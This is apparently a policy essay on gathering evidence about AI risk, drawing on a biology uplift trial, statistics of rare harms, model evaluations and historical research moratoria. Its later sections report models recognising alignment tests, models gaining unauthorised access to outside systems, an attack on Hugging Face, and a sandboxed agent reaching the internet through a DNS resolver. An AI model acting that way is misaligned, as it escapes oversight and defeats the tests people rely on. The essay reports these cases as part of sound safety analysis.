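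The interval is so wide because hardly anyone succeeded. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rate they found without AI, their trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. By a standard calculation, a trial would need more than three times as many people, about 250 in each group, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%.

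There were signs of a modest benefit. On one task, growing cells, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. When the researchers pooled all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

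The models in the trial included o3, which had outscored most virologists on a written test. Yet both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any AI model. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices can't always recognise a wrong answer or think of the right follow-up question, and that people may learn manual skills better by watching them done. A model's score on a written test is therefore poor evidence of what a beginner can do with the model.

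The trial's data were already at least six months old when the result came out in February 2026. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in a reply in October that the company had seen "concerning results" in trials of this kind (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). A policymaker would need the sample sizes and intervals behind that remark before relying on it, but it is a good reason not to treat the 2025 trial as conclusive.

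Two of the trial's funders, the Frontier Model Forum (an industry body of AI developers) and Sentinel Bio, each had a representative on the advisory board, which authorised publication. The funders had no authority over the design. A government could pay for a larger repeat of the trial and let people with no stake in the result decide whether to publish it, subject only to a check for dangerous details.

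### Counting rare harms

A trial can compare two groups when at least some people in each succeed. For rarer events, the simplest evidence is a long record in which nothing went wrong, and a short calculation gives the required length.

Showing with 95% confidence that a product causes a certain harm in fewer than one in a million uses takes about three million uses with no harm, or about 4.7 million if one harm occurs. The first figure comes from the chance of seeing no harm in n uses, which is (1 − p)ⁿ if uses are independent and each has probability p of causing the harm. By convention, statisticians rule out any p that would make this chance less than 5%. The largest p they can't rule out satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, this p is about 3/n for large n, which is one in a million when n is three million.

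AI has a billion weekly users, so even if each used it only once a week, they would reach three million uses in about half an hour. But if one use in a million caused harm, a billion uses would still cause a thousand harms every week. A regulator should therefore set the acceptable rate of harm according to how many people will use the product.

The rule also assumes that somebody notices every harm. If people notice only a tenth of harms, the record has to be ten times as long. This is a small problem when professionals check the work, as in Utah's pilots of AI prescribing, but a large one for fraud, which victims often don't report.

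The assumption that conversations are independent is harder to defend. Millions of harmless conversations with ordinary customers are weak evidence about the first conversation with a determined criminal, and once one person finds a way around a model's safeguards, thousands can copy it. Strictly speaking, a developer should also restart its count of harmless conversations whenever it updates the model.

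Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this reasoning to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report. They took the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles as their standard. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance the cars would have to drive without a death to show they met that standard. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years.

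Cars exactly as safe as human drivers would have a 5% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death. The chance would be about 22% for cars twice as safe and about 74% for cars ten times as safe. A regulator who required a clean record over that distance would often reject cars that would have saved lives.

Measuring the death rate takes much longer than showing that it is below a limit. An estimate accurate to within 20% requires about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human death rate, which would take the same hundred cars 400 years. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 exchange on a mailing list for safety engineers, one contributor asked why anyone would use only a hundred cars. A fleet of 100,000 cars, each driving an hour a day, 250 days a year, would take 14 years. At that rate, the fleet would cover 275 million miles in a little over five months.

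The objection to the 400 years is fair, but putting 100,000 cars on public roads is more or less a commercial release. Kalra and Paddock asked whether companies could prove their cars safe before selling them, and concluded that test-driving alone was not enough. If the cars were only as safe as human drivers, about three people would die over 275 million miles and 96 over 8.8 billion. Regulators can collect crash reports after release, but by then the public is already exposed to the risk.

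Driverless Future, a website about self-driving cars, makes the more technical criticism that the RAND calculation uses deaths, which aren't independent because one crash can kill several people. Counting fatal crashes instead raises the required distance only slightly, to about 290 million miles. Lowering the confidence level to 50% cuts it to 67 million, but few regulators would want to approve a car at that level of confidence.

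There is almost no data on a catastrophe that could happen only once, because each year without one is a single trial for the whole world. ChatGPT came out four years ago, and four years without a catastrophe rule out only an annual chance above about 53%. Showing that the annual chance is below one in a thousand would take some 3,000 such years. Those years would also have to be alike, but each year's models are more capable than the last. If the catastrophe did happen, the evidence might come too late for anyone to use.

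### Substitutes for counting

Engineers who can't wait for a disaster to give them evidence often study near misses, also called precursor events. Suppose AI agents break into outside companies ten times a year, and one break-in in a thousand leads to a catastrophe. We would then expect one catastrophe a century. Investigators can count the break-ins, but the one-in-a-thousand rate is a guess. To show by counting that the rate is no higher, they would need 3,000 break-ins that all ended harmlessly, which would take 300 years.

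Even counting the precursors is difficult. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed some records, which the company found in August while preparing files for METR. Those records contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records, of which 9.2 million showed signs of internet access, and found nothing else as serious.

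The rate depends almost entirely on which records are counted. Three incidents in 141,000 records is one in 47,000, while four in 481 million is one in 120 million. The lower rate is misleading for most purposes because the wider search included many records in which the model could not reach the internet. Investigators learned more from the details of the incidents than from the rate. All four happened in tests built by the same outside partner, where a configuration error had connected the model to the real internet after it had been told it was in a simulation. These details are enough to show that this kind of failure happens and to fix its immediate cause, but not to estimate the chance of a disaster.

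Another approach is to divide a threat into steps and test each one separately. If a novice can't complete one essential step, the whole plan fails, so reliable failure at one step is strong evidence of safety. Success at every step is weaker evidence of danger. Hong and colleagues, for example, didn't test whether participants could acquire materials, set up a laboratory or combine the steps into one project. Failure in their eight-week study also doesn't show that someone with more time and determination would fail.

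Developers also divide their safety arguments into components. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, divides its case about misalignment, meaning AI that pursues aims its developers didn't intend, into eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that harm from known misalignment is low. Critics can then challenge one claim at a time, but multiplying the probabilities is risky. Three safeguards that each fail once in a hundred times will all fail together once in a million times if their failures are independent, but once in a hundred times if a single flaw defeats all three. One possible flaw of this kind, which the report acknowledges, is that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

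Expert forecasts are quick and cheap, and the biology trial is a rare chance to check some. Before the results were known, subject experts and superforecasters predicted that 12% of participants would succeed without AI and 27% with it. The forecast for participants with AI was about five times too high. The researchers had planned their trial around even higher figures, which is why it was too small. Forecasts can help a government choose what to study first, and it can check their accuracy when the question resolves within a year or two, but nobody can check a forecast of extinction in time to use it. It is more productive to ask people who disagree about extinction which finding in the next two years would change their minds, and then fund a study that could produce it.

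Analogies give no probabilities unless the two cases share a mechanism. Regulators can compare the crash rates of self-driving cars and human drivers because both use the same roads, but no older technology provides a failure rate for software agents that act on their own. Past cases are better evidence of how people behave. A government can learn from the history of nanomaterials how companies respond when asked to volunteer data, and there is little reason to expect AI companies to respond very differently.

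### Why tests of frontier models give weak assurance

Since none of these substitutes is very satisfactory, governments and companies rely heavily on testing models directly. If a test finds a dangerous ability, that is good evidence that the model has it, but a test that finds nothing is much harder to interpret.

Part of the difficulty is that evaluators are running out of hard tasks. In June 2026 METR (2026) gave Claude Mythos 5 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to establish quickly what the model could not do. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier evaluations, and METR could not use the tasks to put an upper limit on its abilities. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it had to rely partly on past trends and on information from Anthropic. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and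 colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure.

Tests of behaviour have a different weakness, which is that a model may behave well only when it suspects it is being tested. This was METR's (2026) main disagreement with Anthropic's report on whether Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users' work. The UK's AI Security Institute found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

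A model that suspects it is being tested may behave differently, and if it does, the test can be much less informative. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous tendency, and a test would detect it 80% of the time. After a clean result, the chance falls to about 2%. If the model can recognise the test and the true detection rate is 10%, the chance falls only to about 9%. That rate is also well below the 28% that made a halt worthwhile in the earlier example.

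In practice nobody knows the detection rate, and outside reviewers have to judge a company's whole argument. In October 2026 METR published its review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, catastrophic risk from misalignment in its models was low (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers based their assessment solely on Anthropic's internal version of its risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither.

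Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

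A policymaker could reasonably accept that conclusion for the models of July 2026, but extending it to their successors would be a mistake. Jurkovic and colleagues based their agreement on what the models could not yet do. Yet in June, METR's own tests had failed to find the limits of Mythos 5, one of the main models in the report. Those tests covered software and research rather than deception, so the two findings don't contradict each other. But as models improve, limited capability will become a weaker reason for reassurance, and developers will need better evidence that their safeguards and training work.

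## Halting an activity while it is studied: recombinant DNA, modified crops and dangerous viruses

If tests of a technology can't give enough assurance, a government can halt its use until researchers have studied it. In the earlier worked example, a halt without a study was worth less than no halt at all, so it matters whether people use the time for study. Biologists have been through several such halts since 1974, and governments learned something useful from a few of them but almost nothing from others.

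### Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1982

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists make by joining pieces from different organisms. In a typical experiment of the 1970s, they used an enzyme to cut open a plasmid, a small loop of bacterial DNA, and inserted a gene from another species. They then put the plasmid back into a bacterium, which copied the foreign gene each time it divided. The usual bacterium was *E. coli*, which also lives in the human gut. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put genes from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into *E. coli*. In 1971 a colleague warned him about the danger, and Berg postponed that part of his work.

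Three years later, Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to do the same. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, describes the two kinds of experiment they wanted to stop. One would give bacteria antibiotic resistance, or an ability to make toxins, that they didn't already have. The other would join DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or to the DNA of other viruses. The halt was to last until scientists had better evaluated the hazards or found ways to stop the new molecules from spreading.

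The letter asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to appoint an advisory committee, and it called for an international conference early the next year. It did not set up an experiment to evaluate those hazards. Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, everyone observed the halt. Cheating would have gained them little, because scientists get credit for their work only by publishing it, and publication would have exposed a violation (Russell, 1984, *The international politics and operational control of potentially dangerous technology*).

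The conference brought about 150 scientists from more than a dozen countries to Asilomar, on the Californian coast, in February 1975. On the last morning, the biologist Sydney Brenner proposed testing opinion on the sentence "Work should proceed, but with appropriate safeguards; the pause is over." Nearly everyone raised a hand in favour. Only four or five people opposed the final statement, including James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA.

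The halt lasted seven months. Its most useful result was the idea that, as a safeguard in addition to sealing off the laboratory, scientists could use bacteria too weak to survive outside it. The people at Asilomar ended the halt even though they still had no good measure of the danger.

In 1976 the NIH issued guidelines that were mandatory for the researchers it funded, and other federal agencies adopted them. Talbot describes the guidelines in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*. They prohibited some experiments and assigned the others levels of physical and biological containment. Physical containment ranged from P1, an ordinary hospital microbiology laboratory, to P4, where scientists worked through glove ports in airtight cabinets. The lowest level of biological containment, EK1, allowed the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*,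 K-12. EK2 required a version so weakened that, on average, only one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory, and EK3 required tests on animals to confirm this. Since nobody had data on the risks, the guidelines generally required more containment when the foreign DNA came from a species closely related to humans.

The guidelines did not bind private companies, and they were harder to follow than the halt. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco used a plasmid that the NIH had not yet certified. The team said this was a mistake and repeated the work with a certified plasmid, finishing the whole experiment three weeks after the NIH certified it. Russell thinks the violation mattered less for safety than for the head start it gave the team over more careful competitors.

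Cambridge, Massachusetts, the home of Harvard and MIT, had its own halt. In 1976 the city council asked for a six-month stop to all P3 and P4 research while a board of residents studied the question. The members, who included a nurse, a social worker and a former mayor who sold heating oil, knew nothing about recombinant DNA when they started. They heard more than 75 hours of testimony and recommended in January 1977 that the research go ahead under the NIH guidelines with a few additions. The council adopted the report the next month. The board told the council, almost on schedule, what an informed group of residents would accept, but it discovered nothing new about the hazards.

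### The polyoma experiments

People feared that *E. coli* could carry a virus's genes into an animal and start an infection. The most direct test used polyoma, a virus that isn't known to harm people but infects mice so easily that researchers would have a good chance of detecting such an infection. A team at the NIH inserted the virus's complete DNA into plasmids and into a virus that infects bacteria, then grew both in a weakened K-12 strain of *E. coli*. They fed the resulting material to some mice and injected it into others, then checked whether the mice became infected with polyoma.

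Mark Israel, Hardy Chan, Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin published the results in *Science* in March 1979. Mice that had eaten the bacteria did not become infected. Injecting the bacteria was a harsher test because it bypassed the gut's defences, but even then the team estimated that the viral DNA in bacteria was at least ten million times less infectious than the virus itself.

A European team later did a related experiment on mouse cells in culture, and the results reached the responsible European committee in February 1980. None of the recombinant molecules was as infectious as the plain viral DNA, and most were much less so (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025, *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*).

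These results were reassuring about polyoma in weakened bacteria, but the public was asking a broader question. According to an opinion column in Grist, the historian Susan Wright found a transcript of a 1976 meeting where NIH virologists planned the test. They discussed using bacteria that were good at infecting animals, which would have been closer to the worst case, but chose weakened ones, partly because they worried about the politics. One of them called it "molecular politics, not molecular biology". The column also claims that the bacteria gave some animals tumours, but the abstracts of the published papers don't mention this, so the claim is weak evidence. The objection to the choice of bacteria is more serious, because a negative result with a weak strain is little evidence about a hardier one.

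The rules also delayed the experiments meant to test the risks. The guidelines classed the polyoma work as dangerous enough to need a P4 laboratory, and in 1977 Time's *DOOMSDAY* reported that "worst case" experiments with tumour viruses were still waiting for the first such laboratories. Fredrickson, who directed the NIH during most of this period, later wrote in a memoir that the rules agreed at Asilomar "paradoxically hobbled determination of the actual risks". A rule-maker could have avoided some of this delay by giving risk experiments first claim on suitable laboratories, or by building one before issuing the rules.

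### Why the NIH relaxed the rules

Restrictions on recombinant DNA research were eased before the polyoma results were published. Scientists had ended the halt four years earlier, and the NIH made its first big relaxation in December 1978, about ten weeks before publication. It lowered the containment level for most experiments and exempted the ones it considered safest. The NIH didn't finish its general plan for studying the risks until September 1979.

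Officials may have heard early results, since Rowe also sat on the committee that advised on the guidelines. But that committee had published its first proposal to relax them in September 1977, so the process must have started for other reasons.

One was expert opinion on K-12. In June 1977 the NIH gathered specialists in infectious disease at Falmouth, Massachusetts, who agreed that inserting random pieces of DNA from higher organisms was very unlikely to turn K-12 into a germ that could cause an epidemic. The chairman, Sherwood Gorbach, reported this to the NIH in a letter that was quoted around the world. Russell recounts a detailed critique of the letter by Sheldon Krimsky, a policy scholar who served on the NIH committee. Gorbach had considered only whether K-12 could become as dangerous as the *E. coli* strains already known to cause disease, which left out new kinds of harm. The experts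 had also not settled whether K-12 could pass its foreign genes to hardier bacteria in the gut. Several participants complained that Gorbach had exaggerated how far they agreed.

A second workshop, at Ascot in England in January 1978, dealt with viruses, and its reasoning was better. Bacteria lack the enzymes that animal cells use to make complete animal viruses, so the participants concluded that keeping viral DNA in *E. coli* was no more dangerous than handling the virus itself, and usually less so. The argument was good, though it was based on known biology rather than measurement, and the polyoma experiments later supported it.

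Pressure also came from abroad. The European Molecular Biology Organization (EMBO), which represented leading biologists in western Europe, had held since 1976 that rules should be no stricter than the American guidelines. By December 1977, French officials had drafted looser rules, and they approved a virus experiment in a P3 laboratory that would have needed P4 in the United States. That month an EMBO representative told an NIH hearing that Europeans were already doing work that American scientists could not. The NIH agreed to hold the Ascot workshop just over a month later, and Rowe and Martin helped organise it.

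Members of Congress added to the pressure by introducing 16 bills on recombinant DNA in 1977. At first many scientists were willing to accept a law that extended the NIH guidelines to everybody, including companies. They turned against it when an amendment would have raised the fine for a violation from $5,000 to $50,000 a day and other proposals would have let towns impose harsher rules. They lobbied hard, using Gorbach's letter, and none of the bills reached the floor of either chamber. Because they wanted to stop the bills, the people who understood the risks best had an interest in saying that the risks were small.

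Wright (2016) makes the most sweeping claim, arguing in *Molecular Politics in a Global Economy* that "the exertion of social interests" settled the matter, not the resolution of technical problems. The dates support much of that view, but it gives too little weight to the Ascot argument, which would have been a reason to relax the rules on viruses even if European and American laboratories had not been competing. Social interests better explain why the NIH didn't wait for answers to the questions left open at Falmouth.

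The relaxation turned out well. Talbot wrote in 1983 that researchers in thousands of laboratories had made millions of recombinant clones over ten years and that nobody had demonstrated a hazard. Russell objected to this sort of reasoning because only a small proportion of the work had involved looking for harm. His logic was right, although an epidemic would have been hard to miss even if nobody had been looking for one.

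### Revising the guidelines every three months

The NIH did use the polyoma results, because it had made its guidelines easy to change. The 1976 version had no procedure for revising them. LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who later served three terms on the NIH committee, wrote in the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that this omission may have been a bigger problem than the strictness of the original rules. Without a procedure, even proposing a change could look like an attempt to violate the rules.

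The 1978 version of the NIH's recombinant DNA guidelines let anyone propose an amendment. The NIH had to publish the proposal at least 30 days before a committee meeting (Congressional Research Service, 1982). The committee then discussed the proposal and the public's comments in an open session and voted, after which a named official made the final decision and published it. The NIH also enlarged the committee, which had been made up almost entirely of scientists, to 25 voting members. At least six had to know about other subjects, such as law, public attitudes or the environment. The new guidelines moved the burden of proof towards people who wanted special precautions.

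In 1979 Rowe proposed exempting most experiments with K-12 from the guidelines, citing his own results among others. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist who had been one of the first to urge caution but had since become much less worried, objected that much of the evidence came from weakened K-12, while the exemption would also cover the ordinary strain. He also argued that the NIH had already used much of the same evidence to justify relaxing the guidelines in 1978, so it shouldn't count again. The committee voted ten to four for the exemption. The NIH director refused it but accepted lower containment levels.

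This was a reasonable use of incomplete evidence, because the results justified a smaller step than their author wanted and a further step was easy to take later. Amendments followed about every three months until at least August 1982, exempting more classes of experiment, lowering containment levels and removing many requirements for prior approval. By about that time, Walters wrote, the committee had essentially finished the task set at Asilomar, and local institutions handled most of what remained. He estimated that Asilomar and the committee had delayed the research by two or three years at most.

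The 1974 halt therefore produced safeguards and time to organise, but little evidence. The evidence came from the restricted research that followed, mostly too late to inform the largest decision but in time for many smaller ones.

### Modified crops in Britain

British officials combined their halt on modified crops with a study from the start. In the late 1990s, biotechnology companies wanted to sell British farmers beet, maize and oilseed rape with added genes that let the plants survive a powerful weedkiller. A farmer could then spray the whole field and kill only the weeds. English Nature, the government's adviser on wildlife, worried that this would remove too many weeds. Many farmland insects and birds depend on weeds and their seeds, and the numbers of these animals were already falling.

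The companies agreed not to grow the crops commercially until the government had studied them in the Farm Scale Evaluations, which cost about £6 million. After a pilot year in 1999, researchers ran full trials of the three spring-sown crops from 2000 and published the results in October 2003. They reported on a fourth crop, winter oilseed rape, in 2005.

The researchers split each field in two and sowed one half, chosen at random, with the modified crop and the other with a conventional variety, which the farmer sprayed in the usual way. Farms differ greatly in their soil, weather and weeds, but the two halves of a field are much alike, so comparing them removes most of this variation. The researchers calculated that about 60 fields per crop would give them at least an 80% chance of detecting a 1.5-fold difference in a typical count of plants or insects. They could calculate this with some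 confidence because ecologists already knew roughly how much such counts vary, whereas the designers of the 2025 biology trial with novices had no comparable data.

The results differed by crop. In one of the papers from the trials, Matthew Heard and colleagues found that weeds in the modified beet and spring rape weighed between a third and a sixth as much as weeds in the conventional halves, and shed correspondingly fewer seeds. The soil in those modified halves still held about 20% fewer weed seeds in later seasons. But in maize, late-season weeds in the modified halves weighed 82% more and shed 87% more seeds. Related papers found fewer butterflies in the modified beet and rape.

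Maize differed mainly because of what farmers were spraying on the conventional crop. Most used atrazine or a similar chemical, which killed weeds more thoroughly than the new weedkiller did. The European Union decided to withdraw atrazine in the same month as the results came out, so the maize result might no longer apply. The researchers reanalysed their data and concluded that the advantage of modified maize would probably shrink without atrazine but not disappear. This was less certain than the main result because farmers had used something else on only a few of the fields.

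People on both sides complained, correctly, that the trials had tested weedkillers and not genes. A conventionally bred plant with the same tolerance would presumably have had the same effect, and the trials could not show whether genetic modification in general was good or bad for wildlife, or whether the crops were safe to eat. But English Nature had been concerned about how farmers would use these particular crops, so the trials answered the question that had led to the halt. The complaint is better directed at politicians and newspapers that treated the results as if they applied to all modified crops.

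The government acted on the results. In March 2004 Margaret Beckett, the environment secretary, said that Britain would oppose growing the beet and rape with the weedkiller regimes used in the trials. She agreed in principle to the maize, on conditions that included further study of what would happen without atrazine. Three weeks later Bayer, which owned the maize, dropped its plans to sell it in Britain. It said that the variety was already five years old, and that the conditions and the time needed to meet them made it uneconomic.

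No farmer then grew modified maize commercially in Britain, even though it was the one crop that had done well. The evidence determined the government's position on maize, but critics of the trials can fairly say that it didn't determine the outcome, because the government could not make Bayer sell seed. A company that waits years for a study may no longer want the product when the study ends, and the studies don't measure this drawback of halts.

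### The European freeze on new crops

At about the same time, the European Union halted approvals of new modified crops for longer and learned less from doing so. The halt began after October 1998, although no law required it. In June 1999 the environment ministers of Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg said they would block approvals until the Union had rules for labelling modified foods and tracing them through the supply chain. Together they had enough votes to do so. The Union adopted those rules in 2003, and in May 2004 the European Commission approved a modified sweetcorn for import.

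The freeze was to end once the Union passed new legislation, which it did, and no finding about the crops was required. Scientists in Europe continued their research into the safety of modified crops during those years, some of it with European funding, but ministers had not said which results would make them vote for or against an approval. The ministers were as divided at the end of the freeze as at the beginning. They failed to agree on the sweetcorn, so the decision passed to the Commission, which approved the sweetcorn.

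The United States, Canada and Argentina had meanwhile complained to the World Trade Organization. In 2006 a panel found that the freeze had caused undue delay in handling applications, which broke trade rules. It did not decide whether the crops were safe. The European governments might reply that they wanted to use labels to restore public trust after the scandal over mad cow disease. That is a legitimate purpose, and shoppers did gain information, but regulators learned very little that would help them judge the next crop.

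### Dangerous viruses

The American halt on virus research came with a serious study, but the study couldn't measure what people most wanted to know. In gain-of-function research, scientists change a virus so that it can do something new, such as spread more easily between mammals. In 2011 two teams announced that they had made a bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets. Supporters said this would help health officials recognise dangerous mutations in wild birds. Critics feared that an altered virus would escape from a laboratory and cause a pandemic. Before that halt, flu researchers had stopped this work voluntarily in January 2012, for what they said would be 60 days. They resumed a year later, after governments had written new safety rules, but they had not commissioned a study of the risk.

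In 2014 American government laboratories mishandled anthrax and bird flu samples, and staff found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom. That October the White House stopped new funding for experiments that could be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or easier to spread between them through the air. It also asked researchers who already had funding to pause. *The New York Times* later counted 21 affected projects, 10 of which the NIH allowed to continue. Some of those involved MERS, which was killing people in the Middle East at the time.

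The government asked an advisory board on biosecurity to recommend a policy, and the NIH paid a consulting firm, Gryphon Scientific, to assess the risks and benefits. Gryphon's 2016 report ran to more than 1,000 pages. For each type of research, it estimated how much more harm an accident would cause with a modified virus than with an unmodified one.

Gryphon could not provide a credible figure for how often accidents would happen, because laboratories had published too little about their mistakes and hardly anyone had studied how often people make errors in high-containment work. Scientists had tried to estimate the absolute risk, but two of their estimates differed by a factor of more than a million. Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby, who wanted tighter limits, estimated in 2014 that each year of such work in one laboratory had between a 0.01% and a 0.1% chance of starting a pandemic. Ron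 Fouchier, who had led one of the ferret experiments, calculated that his research would cause a pandemic less than once in 33 billion years. Gryphon also did not quantify most of the benefits, so nobody could calculate whether they outweighed the risks.

The relative estimates were still useful because they showed that some modifications added a great deal of risk and others almost none. In May 2016 the advisory board recommended extra oversight for only a small part of the research. In December 2017 the government lifted the pause and required a panel of officials to review any project likely to produce an enhanced version of a potential pandemic virus before the health department funded it. Officials used the assessment to decide which research to review, but had to decide how strict to be without knowing the size of the danger. They also ended the pause without creating a comprehensive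 national system for reporting laboratory accidents, which would have given the next assessment better data.

The next halt came in May 2025, when President Trump signed an executive order suspending federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". A replacement for the 2017 policy was due to take effect the next day. The order gave officials 120 days to write a different policy but did not commission an assessment of the risks. That summer the NIH suspended dozens of studies, including some on tuberculosis, while scientists argued about which experiments the order covered. The deadline passed in September without a new policy.

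### What the informative halts had in common

It would be too simple to say that a halt works if somebody attaches a study to it. People were waiting for something in every case, and usually got it, but only some of it was evidence about the risk:

| Halt | What people were waiting for | What they got |
|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | A conference | Safeguards, and little evidence on the hazards |
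| Cambridge, 1976–77 | A report by residents | A recommendation the council adopted |
| British crops, 1999–2004 | Field trials | Measured effects on wildlife, before the decision |
| European crops, 1998–2004 | Labelling and tracing rules | The rules |
| American virus research, 2014–17 | A risk-benefit assessment and a policy | A ranking of experiments by risk, and a policy |
| American virus research, from 2025 | A policy within 120 days | No policy by the deadline |

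The British halt applied only to commercial growing, so researchers could still plant the crops on dozens of farms for the trials. The American guidelines on recombinant DNA put experiments meant to assess risk under the same restrictions as the research in question. Any moratorium, including a pause on AI, should therefore state which experiments may continue and where.

The British researchers also had a question that a few years of fieldwork could answer. Weeds are easy to count, and a bad result would have reduced wildlife in some farmers' fields for a few seasons. Researchers can't release an enhanced flu virus from a laboratory to see what it does, so Gryphon needed records from laboratories, which had mostly not kept them. A longer pause would not have helped unless laboratories had started doing so. When the direct experiment is too dangerous, the most useful work during a halt may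 be collecting ordinary data on accidents, which doesn't require a halt.

It also helped when a decision depended on the study. The British government had to take a position on each crop, and the Cambridge council had given itself six months. The companies also wanted an answer, because they couldn't sell anything until the trials were over. The European ministers who blocked approvals could keep doing so with few consequences for themselves, and no result obliged them to vote again. A deadline alone isn't enough, as the American deadline of 2025 showed. Someone has to be responsible for both the study and the deadline, and have enough money and staff to finish the study.

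Even a well-designed halt may produce its best evidence after the main decision. The polyoma results would have had little effect if the NIH had made its rules permanent in December 1978. But the committee met every few months and could change one rule at a time, so Rowe's evidence and Curtiss's objections to it could still affect the rules in 1979.

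## Whether a pause on advanced AI would produce evidence

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns about AI risk, published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training its largest models for at least six months. Thousands of people signed it, but no major developer stopped. People have since proposed several other kinds of halt, and in 2026 OpenAI twice paused its own training. Supporters mostly argue that a pause would prevent harm. Most of the proposals hardly address whether anyone would learn enough from a pause to make a better decision afterwards.

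### What each proposal would stop

The 2023 letter called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The signatories wanted laboratories and independent experts to use that time to write shared safety protocols, and governments to step in if the companies refused to pause. Like the 1974 halt on recombinant DNA research, the pause would mainly have produced safeguards, and any evidence about the hazards would have been a by-product.

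Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used the time well. Models then could not act coherently as agents or do much to deceive people. He compares studying their alignment to learning about human psychology from experiments on bacteria. Amodei runs one of the companies that the 2023 open letter asked to pause, and he overstates the point a little. Microsoft's Bing Chat had started threatening users a few weeks before the letter, so there was at least one failure to investigate. But he is probably right that six months of work on those models would have revealed little about today's agents.

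In October 2025 the same institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so. This condition at least depends on a finding, but the statement doesn't specify who would do the research or decide that scientists agreed. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, has since proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, partly by slowing research and forcing companies to be more open.

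On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed instead that AI companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits would loosen as safety methods improve, and a company would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026) argues in *People must remain in control of the future* that the proposal amounts to having no limits. That criticism is harsh, but it will be hard to refute until somebody puts a number on the limits.

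US Senate negotiators have been drafting a bill that would let the government block the release of the most advanced models if it judged them unsafe. The developer could challenge the decision in federal court. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported in mid-September that the negotiators had published no text and were still arguing about who would run the safety tests.

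| Proposal | What would stop | Work during the halt | Who would do it | What would end the halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | Training of models more powerful than GPT-4 | Writing safety protocols | Laboratories and outside experts | At least six months; no particular finding |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Development of superintelligence | Not stated | Not stated | Scientific consensus and public support |
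| Senate draft, September 2026 | Release of models judged unsafe | Safety tests | In dispute | Not yet public |
| Altman and Brockman, November 2026 | Progress past each agreed limit | Improving safeguards, starting with monitoring | AI companies | Showing that the safeguards are sufficient |

The Senate's power to block releases would not have prevented the most alarming incidents so far, because the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were still in testing. Blocking release does guard against misuse by the public, such as getting help with biological weapons. It also lets tests continue and gives the developer a reason to want them finished, roughly as the British halt on genetically modified crops did.

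### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI first paused training for two weeks in late July 2026, after the Hugging Face attack. On 18 August it announced better security and monitoring for its sandboxes, the sealed-off computing environments where it tests unreleased models. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) reports that on 20 September, during an information-search test, an agent that was supposed to have no internet access found it could reach a DNS resolver, which translates website names into numerical addresses. The agent used the resolver to send queries to a public chatbot.

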